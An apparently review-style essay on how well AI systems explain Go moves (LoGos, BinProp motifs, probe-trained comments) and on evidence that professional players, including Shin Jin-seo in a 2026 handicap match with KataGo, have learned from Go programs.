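Writing an analysis first seems to help LoGos choose moves. When the first stage of training taught the smaller version to name a move without analysis, it stayed below 50 percent even after the second stage. But the template consists mostly of moves and win rates, so this doesn't show that the Go vocabulary helps. One published training example includes the comment that C10, the chosen move, "effectively controls the left side of the board", but the other two candidates, D10 and C9, are right next to it.

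No engine runs while LoGos answers. The continuations and win rates in its analysis are text that it has learned to produce, and they don't come from a search. In one sample answer, Black has opened at Q16 and LoGos considers D4, D3 and D16 for White. It gives all three a win rate of 52.3 percent and chooses D4, partly because corners come before sides, although all three moves are in corners. It also describes D16 as an attachment, when the only stone on the board is 12 lines away. Ma and colleagues present this answer as a success. (LoGos wrote it in Chinese, so the translation may be responsible for some of the oddities.)

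More than twenty amateur players rated a sample of answers, judging the move and the explanation separately:

| Explanation | Correct move | Incorrect move |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 121 | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 60 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 37 | 3 |

LoGos chose a good move in 218 of the 226 cases, but raters judged its explanation correct for only 121 of those 218 moves (about 56 percent). They also judged the explanation correct for four of the eight bad moves. This illustrates that a statement can be true of a move without being a reason to play it, though eight cases are too few for a comparison.

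Some of the mistakes were simple naming errors. LoGos called D17 a star point, but the star point is D16, one line below. It called F17 a knight's move from a stone on D17, though it is a one-space jump. Both moves were good, so these errors did not harm its play, and training did not reward correcting them.

One of the ambiguous explanations concerns a position in which LoGos correctly chose O4 for White. LoGos wrote that the move neutralised Black's offensive and established "a solid base for our side in the lower right". Ma and colleagues consider this far from incorrect but not very informative. They write that a player would normally say that O4 cuts Black's connection in the lower right and punishes Black for overplaying there.

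The difference matters for contrast, the test of whether a reason distinguishes a move from its alternatives. Anyone can check on the board whether O4 cuts Black's stones apart, and most nearby moves would not, though many of them could give White a solid base. Ma and colleagues' other example of an ambiguous explanation is that an opening move is "establishing strong positional influence", which would fit a large share of reasonable opening moves.

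A bad reason for a move may sometimes be closer to what produced it than a good one. In a game it lost, LoGos wrote that it needed to respond to Black's challenge at H8 and played nearby, while KataGo preferred H16. Ma and colleagues point out that answering the last move locally is a common pattern and easy to learn from game records. If that habit produced the mistake, LoGos's explanation was fairly faithful.

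### Atari, with one stone moved

*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (Chen, Deng and Paullada, 2026) tests whether the terms a language model uses match the position on the board. The test uses atari, which has an exact definition, whereas raters can disagree about whether a move builds influence.

The researchers trained the smaller LoGos model further on 9,398 moves from the Go Teaching Ladder reviews. For each move, the training text gave a Go term, KataGo's win rate and the reviewer's comment. A rule-based program chose each term from five: atari, connect, stretch, hane (a move that bends around an enemy stone) and tiger's mouth (a shape that guards a point on three sides). After this training, the model could write a term, a win rate and a comment for a given position and proposed move.

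The main test uses 1,000 pairs of positions, X and Y, that differ only in where one stone is. Suppose Black is to move. In X, a move at A puts a white group in atari. In Y, the relocated stone leaves the group with an extra liberty, so the same move is no longer atari. Both boards also have a valuable point B elsewhere.

In X, the atari at A is sente. White has to save the threatened stones, so Black can play A first and then get B as well. If Black plays A in Y, White ignores it and takes B. In one of the pairs, the atari in X threatens five white stones, and capturing them would also rescue four black ones.

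A further 500 positions, called Z, separate atari from sente. Here A is atari, but the threatened stones are worth so little that White does better to give them up and play elsewhere. KataGo's average win rates show how much depends on the distinction:

| Position | Is A atari? | Must White answer? | Win rate after A | Win rate after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Yes | Yes | 48.0% | 52.9% |
| Y | No | No | 4.6% | 48.6% |
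| Z | Yes | No | 3.8% | 47.9% |

The model labelled A correctly in both positions in 14.6 percent of the pairs. It wrote "atari" for both in 58.1 percent and another term for both in 25.8 percent. Tossing a coin for each position would have got 25 percent of the pairs right.

The model did worse than a coin flip because it usually gave the same answer twice. It changed its answer in the right direction in 14.6 percent of pairs and in the wrong direction in 1.5 percent, so the extra liberty had some effect. It also correctly gave B some other term in both positions in 91.8 percent of pairs. Chen and colleagues suggest that it recognises the look of a group with few liberties but doesn't reliably work out whether exactly one is left. A few lines of ordinary code can count the liberties of a group of any size without error, but Chen and colleagues found that the model did worse on larger groups,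 which fits their suggestion. In positions with a real atari on a single group, it recognised the atari 69.8 percent of the time when the group had two stones and 58.0 percent when it had five or more.

### A label that comes with a preference

Chen and colleagues also asked whether the terms the model used were related to the win rates it gave the moves. This was difficult to measure because most of those win rates were close to 0 or 100 percent. They therefore counted a preference only when the model rated one move above 50 percent and the other below, which happened in roughly one position in ten.

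In Y, where A is a serious mistake, the model expressed a preference in 87 positions and chose A in 70 of them. In Z it did so in 45 positions and chose A in 24. The percentages that Chen and colleagues report also let a reader work out how often the preference went with each label:

| Position | Preferred A after labelling it atari | Preferred A after another label |
|---|---|---|
| X | 72 of 75 | 9 of 22 |
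| Y | 59 of 65 | 11 of 22 |
| Z | 19 of 26 | 5 of 19 |

Moves labelled "atari" were judged more favourably, whether or not the label was true or the move was good. The label is false in Y, and in Z it is true but gives Black no reason to play there, because White won't answer. The term seems to serve partly as praise, as "good shape" does when a player can't say what is good about the shape.

Chen and colleagues claim only that the label and the preference are associated, and the numbers don't show that the label causes the preference. The model writes the term before the win rate, so the word "atari" could raise the win rate that follows. Or a single impression, that the white group is in trouble, could produce both. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by inserting "atari" or "connect" into the model's answer and seeing whether the win rate changes. Chen and colleagues did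 not run this experiment.

The test has other limitations. It covers one model, which Chen and colleagues trained themselves, and some of the groups in the table are very small. They also limited the model to short answers with no analysis beforehand, whereas the original LoGos writes at length before answering and might detect the extra liberty more often.

An obvious improvement would be to have ordinary code count the liberties, a search find the continuations, and the language model put the results into words. Chen and colleagues suggest something like this. It should prevent false statements about atari. Deciding whether an atari is sente would still require comparing it with the rest of the board, and the language model would still have to pick the relevant facts from the many true ones.

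### Comments that contain the win rate

In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) tried to tie comments more closely to KataGo's evaluation by changing how a model learns. They trained a small network on 3,373 positions and tested it on 375 others. The network reads the stones, then a comment on the position, and then a label for one of ten ranges of win rate.

During training, a linear classifier was trained to predict the correct range using only the average of the network's activations over the comment. Unlike with an ordinary linear probe, the classifier's errors also updated the network, so training favored storing the evaluation in those activations.

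The classifier then identified the right range for 81.1 percent of new positions, compared with 25.1 percent in a network trained without this extra task. The gap looks larger than it should because, according to the researchers, training never adjusted the classifier in the comparison network. Its score is therefore little evidence of what that network's activations contained. Also, about 56 percent of the positions fall into the two extreme ranges. If the test positions have the same mix, always choosing the more common of the two would be right at least 28 percent of the time.

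More seriously, the researchers describe a collection of real reviews, but they explain in an appendix that templates generated the comments for this experiment from the balance of stones, control of the centre and KataGo's win probability. The comments therefore already contained KataGo's evaluation in some form. Reading it back from the activations is a much smaller achievement than finding it in a human reviewer's remarks about thickness.

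The researchers also paired positions with comments written for other positions. The classifier's answer matched the comment's range in 52 to 55 percent of these cases and the board's own range in about 14 percent, so it depended on the comment even when the comment described a different position.

Ananthula and Kumarappan's main argument is that such training can't make explanations faithful by itself, because the classifier is applied to the network's activations and not to the words a person reads. The extra training rewards the network for storing the evaluation, but never for choosing words that express it. Their example is a model that explains computer programs. Given a program that sorts a list, the model labelled the program's properties correctly, then explained in fluent English that the program adds up the numbers in a list. They acknowledge that they had partly built this failure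 in by training the model on explanations that didn't match the programs.

Even perfect success would have left most of the question unanswered. A comment that conveys a win rate of 29 percent shows who is ahead, which KataGo already displays, but does not explain why.

Ananthula and Kumarappan also print comments on Go positions by o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, which had to describe them without any engine analysis. One comment on a middlegame position mentions thickness, influence, a framework and a cutting point, and reads like a normal review, but the points it names don't match the stones. Another, on a board with only four stones, puts black stones on H16 and P15 and a lone white stone on D5, when White has H4, P4 and P16 and Black has D15.

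Some of these mistakes may have little to do with Go, because the model may have read the diagram upside down. It placed the stones on H4 and D15 at H16 and D5, where they would be if the rows were numbered from the wrong end. In a third example, it described a fight in the lower left as being in the upper left. Newer models may do better, but a student who trusted this comment would look in the wrong corner, and its confident wording gives no sign of the error.

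### Rules instead of comments

A written comment is hard to score because somebody has to decide what it claims. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, avoid this problem by having language models write their reasons as short computer programs, called motifs. Each motif takes a board position and returns true or false. For example, a motif could test whether Black has fewer stones in groups with one or two liberties than White. A motif may be useless, but its meaning is unambiguous and anyone can run it on another position.

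Their explanations are contrastive. They look for rules that are true after the better of two moves and false after the worse one. Since a good move may take time to pay off, they compare positions several moves later. The Go test has 100 starting positions from expert games. In each of them one move leaves the player ahead by 7.5 to 12.5 points, and every alternative that KataGo considered is at least 7.5 points worse. KataGo then plays out many continuations, which end 8 to 12 moves after the starting position and provide three kinds of board:

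- Positive boards follow the best move, and the player is still ahead by at least 7.5 points.
- Negative boards follow a weaker move, and the player is ahead by at most 5 points or is behind.
- Nearby-negative boards also follow the best move, but the player makes a mistake near the end and loses the advantage. Each one shares its path with a good continuation except for the last two moves.

The nearby negatives help detect rules that only identify a board's origin. If the best move is R8, the rule "Black has a stone on R8" may perfectly separate the positive boards from the other negatives. But Black also has that stone on the nearby negatives, where the advantage is gone, so the rule misclassifies them.

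The language model sees four positive and four negative boards, but no nearby negatives. A program then runs each rule on eight new boards of each of the three kinds. The generalisation score is the lowest of the three shares of correct answers. A rule that is right on seven positive boards, six negative boards and two nearby negatives scores 2/8, or 0.25. The score measures transfer only to positions that grew out of the same starting position.

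### How the rules are found

When asked directly for general concepts, language models tended to describe the specific boards they were shown. One of their rules required three black stones on a particular stretch of the board, and another depended only on a fixed block of nine points.

Press and Golubev therefore had each model collect rules before it saw any of the moves it would have to explain. Their method, BinProp, uses 100,000 Go positions in which the player to move is ahead by 7.5 to 15 points and 100,000 in which that player is behind by as much. The model proposes a rule, and a program measures how often it is true in each set. The method keeps a rule if its rate is more than one percentage point higher in the winning positions and it doesn't overlap too much with a better rule. The model gets the results and tries again, 100 times in all.

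To explain a move, the method scores each rule in this collection against the eight boards on display. It takes the share of positive boards on which the rule is true and the share of negative boards on which it is false, and multiplies the lower share by the rule's gap between winning and losing positions. For example, a rule that is true in 40 percent of winning positions and 20 percent of losing ones has a gap of 0.20. If it is true on three of the four positive boards and false on all four negative boards, its score is 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15. The three rules with the highest scores become the explanation.

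The ranking may matter less than it seems. In chess, Press and Golubev found that, for four models, choosing at random among the rules that fitted the boards shown worked about as well as using the formula. Several rules often fit a move, and the method cannot reliably identify which one is the reason for it.

### Territory, influence and liberties again

BinProp raised the Go score of all eight language models that Press and Golubev tested. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest with the method, at 0.314, compared with 0.159 when asked directly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol improved the least, from 0.245 to 0.300.

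Even 0.314 is a low score, because if a rule gave a random answer on every board, the lowest of its three results would average about 0.35. Real rules can do worse than chance because they tend to give the same answer on similar boards. For example, a rule that is true on all the positive boards and all the nearby negatives scores zero. An average of 0.314 can therefore include some good rules along with many that fail completely. The score shows that BinProp's rules transfer better than the ones the models invent on the spot, but not that a typical rule accounts for the move.

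The rules are familiar. One from the model Kimi-K3 estimates territory from the number of stones nearby. Another, from Anthropic's Opus 5, is called "multi-scale box-majority area lead" and compares local influence at two scales. A rule from GPT-5.5 compares the groups that each side threatens and defends, and one from GPT-5.6 Sol counts each side's stones in groups with only one or two liberties.

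The first two resemble the formulas that programmers wrote for influence decades ago, and they probably share the same weakness, since counting nearby stones doesn't show which of them are alive. Their one clear advantage over a comment about influence is that a reader can see from the code exactly what "influence" means.

It is less clear that these rules give reasons. On the positive boards the player is ahead by at least 7.5 points, and on the others by no more than 5. A rule that estimates who controls more of the board roughly calculates the score, so it should often separate the two kinds of board. Saying that Black controls more area ten moves later describes the result of a good move, but not how the move achieved it. The liberty rules do somewhat better because they direct a student to groups in danger, though the student would still have to find out how the move protects or threatens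 them.

None of this tests whether the explanations are faithful to how KataGo chooses its moves. Press and Golubev say their score measures how well the rules distinguish good positions from bad ones, "not whether they reproduce the engine's internal reasoning". They never examine or change the inside of KataGo's network.

They also apply the method to move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. They compare it with three other moves that KataGo rates highly, follow each for eight moves, and show three rules that hold after AlphaGo's move and after none of the others. This is weak evidence, because with enough rules some will fit by chance. For example, the Go collection from Opus 5 contains 35 rules. If they were unrelated and each held on half of all boards, about two of them would be true after one given move and false after three others. The continuations also depend on KataGo's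 evaluation of the position, so they can't show why AlphaGo chose the move in 2016.

The last step is writing the sentences that readers see. In chess, a program puts facts from the board into a standard sentence, a language model rewrites it for readability, and another program checks some of the facts. The generalisation score depends only on the rules, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the finished sentence is clear or complete.

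Press and Golubev asked people to judge the finished explanations only for chess. Fifteen titled players compared pairs of explanations, one from BinProp and one from the same language model without it, and chose the one that better explained why a position favoured White or Black. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9 percent of 232 choices, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 48.5 to 70.9 percent, so the true preference could be no better than even. On questions where all the players agreed, the figure rose to 74.6 percent, but with only 71 choices and an even wider interval. Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63 percent of the time. No Go player took part, so it is still unknown whether one would accept a "multi-scale box-majority area lead" as a reason for a move.

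## What players have learned from the programs

If influence, territory and shape can help players understand some of the programs' moves, players who study with programs should get better at positions they have never seen. Players who only copied moves would improve mainly in the opening, where they could remember what to play. Free programs of superhuman strength have been available since 2017, so professional games should contain some evidence.

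The results of those games can't show whether players have improved, because when both players improve, each still wins about half the time. Researchers therefore compare the players' moves with a program's.

### Seventy-one years of professional moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. (The lead author is Minkyu Shin, not the player Shin Jin-seo.) They scored each move by

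decision quality = 100 − (A − H)

where A is the program's win rate after its own preferred move and H is its win rate after the move the player chose, both in percent. If the program gives 52 percent after its own move and 47 percent after the player's, the player scores 95. They also gave each game a novelty score, which is 60 minus the number of the first move that no earlier game in the database contained. A game that first departs from the record at move 25 scores 35. Both measures cover only the first 60 moves.

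Scientific American reports that the quality of human players' decisions stayed roughly level for 66 years and began to climb after AlphaGo's matches of 2016 and 2017. According to a news story posted in the forum thread *AI makes humans better*, it rose by about 0.7 a year between 2018 and 2021, whereas it had fallen in some earlier years. The story also reports that 62 percent of games contained innovative strategies in 2016 and 88 percent in 2018. Before AlphaGo, new moves were on average worse than familiar ones. Shin and colleagues found that novelty and decision quality tended to rise together over the whole period.

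A rise of 0.7 a year for four years comes to 2.8 percentage points of win rate per move. One player's home computer gives White a 60 percent chance of winning on an empty board with a komi of 7.5 and 44 percent with 6.5, so a single point can be worth 16 percentage points early in the game. At that rate, professionals were losing about a sixth of a point less per move, or about five points less over the 30 moves each of them plays in the opening. The figure is rough because the rate varies with the program and the position, but five points is a substantial lead between professionals.

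Shin and colleagues concluded that memorisation was an unlikely explanation for the improvement in players' moves. They reasoned that if players were only repeating the program's moves from memory, the improvement should disappear once a game left familiar sequences. They looked separately at moves that followed a departure from the program's top choice, moves that followed a new position, and moves later in the opening. Move quality had risen in all three cases.

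### The objection from move 60

*Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a September 2025 blog post by a competitive player, disputes this conclusion. An earlier study by a related group had found that professionals improved only up to move 60, so the later study stopped there. The blogger argues that this most naturally suggests players have memorised the program's favourite openings and have not improved in the part of the game that usually decides it. The blogger also writes that a typical tournament game involves only five to ten real decisions before move 60, and that these matter less than later ones.

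The blogger also explains why the tests for memorisation may have failed. Chess players memorise positions of the whole board, so a new position can mean that their memory has run out. Go players memorise joseki, which are sequences for a single corner. Two players who know ten sequences for each corner can produce 10,000 combinations across the four corners without making up a move, and almost all of those boards will be missing from any database. By move 36 of a practice game the blogger describes, the position had matched none of 80,000 recorded games for 30 moves, yet both players had memorised every move they made in its local setting.

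Departures from the program's top choice have a similar problem. Early in the game, the program often rates more than ten moves almost equally. A player who chooses the fourth-ranked move has departed from the top choice, but the opponent has probably studied the reply.

This criticism of the tests is convincing. Shin and colleagues showed that players do better on boards that are new as a whole, but every part of such a board can have been played before. Choosing the right joseki for the rest of the board still takes judgement, but the novelty score doesn't distinguish that judgement from recall.

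The blogger's own conclusion, that programs have had little effect on how well people play, is less secure. A mistake lowers the win rate more in a close game, so the blogger distrusts comparisons between different stages of a game but thinks comparisons within one stage are safe. Those may be unreliable too. If players now make fewer opening mistakes, their games will tend to be closer at move 60, and the same one-point mistake after that will lower the win rate more than it used to. Players who had not changed at all after move 60 would then seem to have become worse, and players who had improved could seem unchanged. Counting the points lost with each move would largely avoid this.

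*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) studied 749,190 professional moves from around the time when a superhuman program first became publicly available. Players made fewer and smaller errors and agreed with the program more often, and young players improved most. The gains were largest early in the game, when the outcome is most uncertain. Memorisation would produce this pattern, though players seem to have improved somewhat later in the game too. Greater agreement with the program does not show whether players understood its moves or memorised them, because they would play the same moves either way.

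A better test would be to take a joseki that professionals know from the programs and move one nearby stone so that the usual continuation fails. A player relying on memory would tend to continue as usual, while one who understood the purpose of the moves might notice the change. Apparently nobody has tried this with more than a few professionals.

How people study probably matters too. The blogger describes cheaters who consult a program during their games, always play its first suggestion, and still believe they are learning. The blogger also admits to fighting the urge to stop thinking whenever the program is running. One reader, in a discussion titled *how go players disempower themselves to ai*, thinks players would learn more by playing a whole game without help and only then comparing their moves, or just the worst ones, with the program's.

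### How professionals talk now

The vocabulary has changed less than the openings. In *Narratives/concepts of go?* (July 2022), John Fairbairn, who has studied the language of Go texts in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, described the changes he had noticed. He calls his observations speculative, and they rest on his reading of mostly Japanese commentaries rather than a systematic count. Most of the changes he lists involve old words.

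Some Go terms have become more prominent. "Overconcentration" means having too many stones in too small an area, so that their effects overlap. Professionals noticed early on that they could explain much of the programs' play as an attempt to make the opponent's stones overconcentrated. An old Chinese term, which Fairbairn translates as "call and response", refers to a stone near the centre that helps several distant groups at once. He found the idea six times in a single recent commentary, worded differently each time.

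Other words are becoming less common. Some people argue that joseki no longer exist, since the programs replace them within a week, and commentators seem to be moving towards the term "opening sequences". Commentators have also become wary of the word "attacking" and more often write of "chasing" or "harrying".

Japanese commentators increasingly describe thickness with the word *teatsui*, which Fairbairn translates as "proper thickness", as well as the ordinary *atsui*. His example is the early 3-3 invasion, where the wall counts as properly thick only after the final exchange that the programs leave out. The distinction improves the concept of thickness because it explains why professionals may welcome one wall and distrust another that looks much like it.

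Fairbairn thinks the most important change is the emphasis on keeping the initiative, which he defines more broadly than sente. A player has the initiative by controlling where the next move goes, whichever side plays it. He mentions a game in which Sumire Nakamura, a young Japanese professional, extended one line further than tradition recommends. Players used to avoid this because it invites an invasion. Under the newer reasoning, she wants to invite the invasion because doing so lets her decide where the opponent plays. Her opponent chose not to invade, assuming she had studied the invasion beforehand.

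Explanations like these can fit too many moves. Almost any forcing move leaves the opponent with an extra stone somewhere, so a commentator could cite overconcentration for most of them. In the same thread, dhu163 points out that the explanation also needs a reason why the opponent will answer in an area that is already crowded, and a reason why the exchange gains anything. With these added, a commentator can use overconcentration to tell a good forcing move from one that the opponent should ignore.

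### The three-space approach

Even professionals sometimes have no word for a program's move. One example is KataGo's second move in the first game of its handicap match against Shin Jin-seo in July 2026. White moves first in a handicap game, and KataGo opened on the upper left star point. Shin replied in the lower right. KataGo then played on the right side, three spaces from Black's stone in the upper right corner and at the same height, probably at Q12.

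Hong Min-pyo, coach of the Korean national team, said while commentating on television that he had never seen such a move in a lifetime of Go, according to SBS's *AI 카타고에 패배한 신진서 "초반 변칙에 당했다"*. He couldn't tell whether the move approached the corner or split the right side, two standard purposes for a stone in that area. It was too far from the corner for the first and oddly placed for the second.

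Shin told Son, a reporter for Korea JoongAng Daily, that the move "may have been about a one-point mistake" but had made a month's preparation useless, and that he thought of asking for a restart. He still kept a lead into the middle of the game, when he believed being about 13 points ahead would be enough. His 90th move was a mistake, and at move 102 he tried to surround a large white group in the centre. Segye Ilbo's *신진서, 인공지능과 접바둑서 흑 불계패* reports that KataGo saved the group easily and that Shin's chances then collapsed. He resigned after 245 moves.

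If Shin's estimate is right, nothing in the position justifies the three-space approach, because an ordinary move would have been worth a point more. The move worked so well partly because it took Shin out of his preparation. KataGo almost certainly did not choose it for that reason, since the network receives the stones, the recent moves and the rules, but no information about what the opponent has studied.

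Another explanation is possible because KataGo's search counts the margin as well as the win. By Wu's published formula, an extra 0.7 percentage points of winning chances makes up for one lost point on a full board. White started this game with a chance of about 1 percent. If, to use invented figures, the search gave White 1.8 percent after the three-space approach and 1.0 percent after a normal one, it would have rated the three-space approach higher despite the lost point. In Go terms, the move kept more of the board unsettled when White needed Black to make mistakes.

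More ordinary explanations are possible. The search may have rated several moves almost equally and picked one on a tiny difference, or Shin may have been wrong about the point. The operators could also have set KataGo to play differently in handicap games. Shin said that the "setting" differed from what he had studied, which might refer to the program or just to the opening. Segye Ilbo notes that KataGo's first move was not the one it had played in practice games. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *인간 승리···신진서, AI 카타고에 두 점 접바둑 1패 후 2승 ‘역전 우승’* reports that KataGo ran on four graphics cards with up to 20 seconds per move, but does not give the program's settings.

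Someone with the same network and settings could test whether KataGo chose the three-space approach because it was far behind. The position has only four other stones, so it is easy to set up. The researcher would compare the win rate and score lead of the three-space approach with those of ordinary moves, then repeat the search without the handicap stone that Black doesn't need for the local position. If KataGo chose the move only when it was far behind, the score of the game would explain the choice, rather than the stone's influence or shape.

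Shin told The Korea Times after the match that KataGo's weakness was being "too perfect", since it takes no desperate risks even when it is behind. Giving up one point for slightly better chances would be consistent with that description.

### Fifty-three moves from memory

After the first game, Shin said that the opening seemed pointless and that he would try to keep his lead until the endgame. In the second game, KataGo invaded at the 3-3 point in the lower right. International Business Times reports that Shin could have chosen a simpler continuation but chose a joseki that professionals know from AlphaGo. Shin and KataGo played 53 moves in about five minutes.

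Shin played nearly all of this from memory, which was very useful because it left KataGo less room to create complications. He still had to judge that a player with an 18.5-point head start should want a long, settled sequence. The blogger's distinction between memorising and understanding is hard to apply here, because part of Shin's skill was knowing when to rely on memory instead of working out the moves.

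Later in the game Shin had to calculate. At move 102, the same move number as the attack in the first game, he cut a large white group in the centre in two. This time the attack worked, and he won by 4.5 points. Shin told Korea JoongAng Daily that he had checked the clock first and would not have cut if he had been short of time. "Attacking the central group" describes both moves equally well, but he won one game and lost the other because of how the particular fights turned out.

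Seoul Shinmun's *AI로 AI 잡았다… 승률 99% 끝까지 지킨 ‘신공지능’* (2026) reports that in the third game he played thickly from the start, built a large framework from the top of the board into the centre, and turned it into territory. A reporter could have described the game in the same terms fifty years ago. He had practised against KataGo's opening move and chose his reply with how the program tends to play in mind. He won by 11.5 points and was never in serious danger.

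Shin has probably learned as much from programs as anyone. Yangcheng Evening News' *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) reports that he spends over ten hours a day with them and that 37.5 percent of his moves match a program's suggestion, compared with an average of 28.5 percent. According to Asia Today, he told an audience in Seoul in April 2026 that he used to be a fighting player and had tried to become more like the programs, but that nobody should give up their own style to do so. In July he said he had won by giving up his style completely and playing defensively, which he found very hard.

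The match is weak evidence about what Shin understands. He had never won with two stones in practice, and he said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of doing so regularly. A player who wins one such game in five would still win at least two out of three about 10 percent of the time. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the match, believes that without ten years of learning from programs, people would have struggled even with three stones. He may well be right, but testing this would take many games against a single unchanging program, played both by people who have studied with such programs and by people who haven't.

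### Four chess grandmasters

The closest thing to a direct test of whether programs can teach players comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that people don't have and tried to teach them to four of the world's top grandmasters.

They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, something useful for a task with everything irrelevant removed, and they assume that the network stores it as a direction in its activations. To find one, they write down conditions that the direction has to meet, using AlphaZero's search as well as its network, because they want concepts that lead to a plan several moves long. Many directions may meet the conditions. They choose the one with the smallest total of absolute values:

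minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

where each v is the direction's weight on one activation. If (0.6, 0, 0) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) both meet the conditions, their totals are 0.6 and 0.8, and the method prefers the direction that uses a single activation. This favours simple concepts.

The researchers then kept only the concepts that were teachable and new. A concept was teachable if another program without it did better at a related task after learning from examples. It was new if it contained information found in the network's activations for AlphaZero's games but not for human games. The researchers turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles.

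In one of these positions, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue on the side of the board where the battle between the kings seems to be. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side. The four grandmasters tried to solve positions, studied examples with AlphaZero's moves, and then tried again. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves the second time, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans.

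This gives some reason to hope that people can learn concepts from programs. The grandmasters learned from positions and moves, without a name for the concept or an explanation in words. Yet the plan behind the queen move is easy to state in ordinary chess language. Schut and colleagues observe that the concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against traditional principles. They suspect that people, unlike AlphaZero, decide too early which ideas matter in a position.

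The study tested only four players, however, and compared each only with their own earlier score. Some of the improvement could come from practice or from learning what kind of answer to expect. After seeing several positions where the obvious capture is wrong, a grandmaster will start looking for a quiet move whether or not they have learned the concept. The score also measures agreement with AlphaZero, which is not the same as winning more games.

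### What a Go version would need

Researchers could apply the same method to KataGo's network and search. They would have to check that a direction found in the network still works when the board is rotated or reflected, since Leela Zero appears to evaluate ladders through a different channel for each ladder direction. They would also need positions after move 60, where the dispute over professional games is least settled and memorised joseki help least.

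The result would be much easier to interpret with three groups of players. The first would study positions with only KataGo's move and its expected continuation. The second would study the same material with an explanation in terms of influence, territory or shape. The third would spend as long on unrelated positions, to show how much practice alone improves scores. Professionals are scarce, so most of the players would probably have to be strong amateurs.

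In half the test positions, the researchers would change a few stones so that the new idea leads to a bad move. A player who had only learned to expect surprises would do badly on these. Moves should be scored by how many points they lose according to a long search, because scoring them by whether they match KataGo's first choice would penalise moves that are just as good.

Suppose players lose an average of 2.0 points per position before studying. After studying, the group given unrelated positions loses 1.8, the group given only KataGo's moves loses 1.5, and the group given the moves with explanations loses 1.2. Studying KataGo's moves would then have reduced the loss by 0.3 points beyond the effect of practice, and the explanations would have reduced it by another 0.3. If both groups that studied KataGo's moves lost 1.5 instead, the players would have learned something from the program,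 but explaining its moves in terms of influence, territory and shape would have added nothing.
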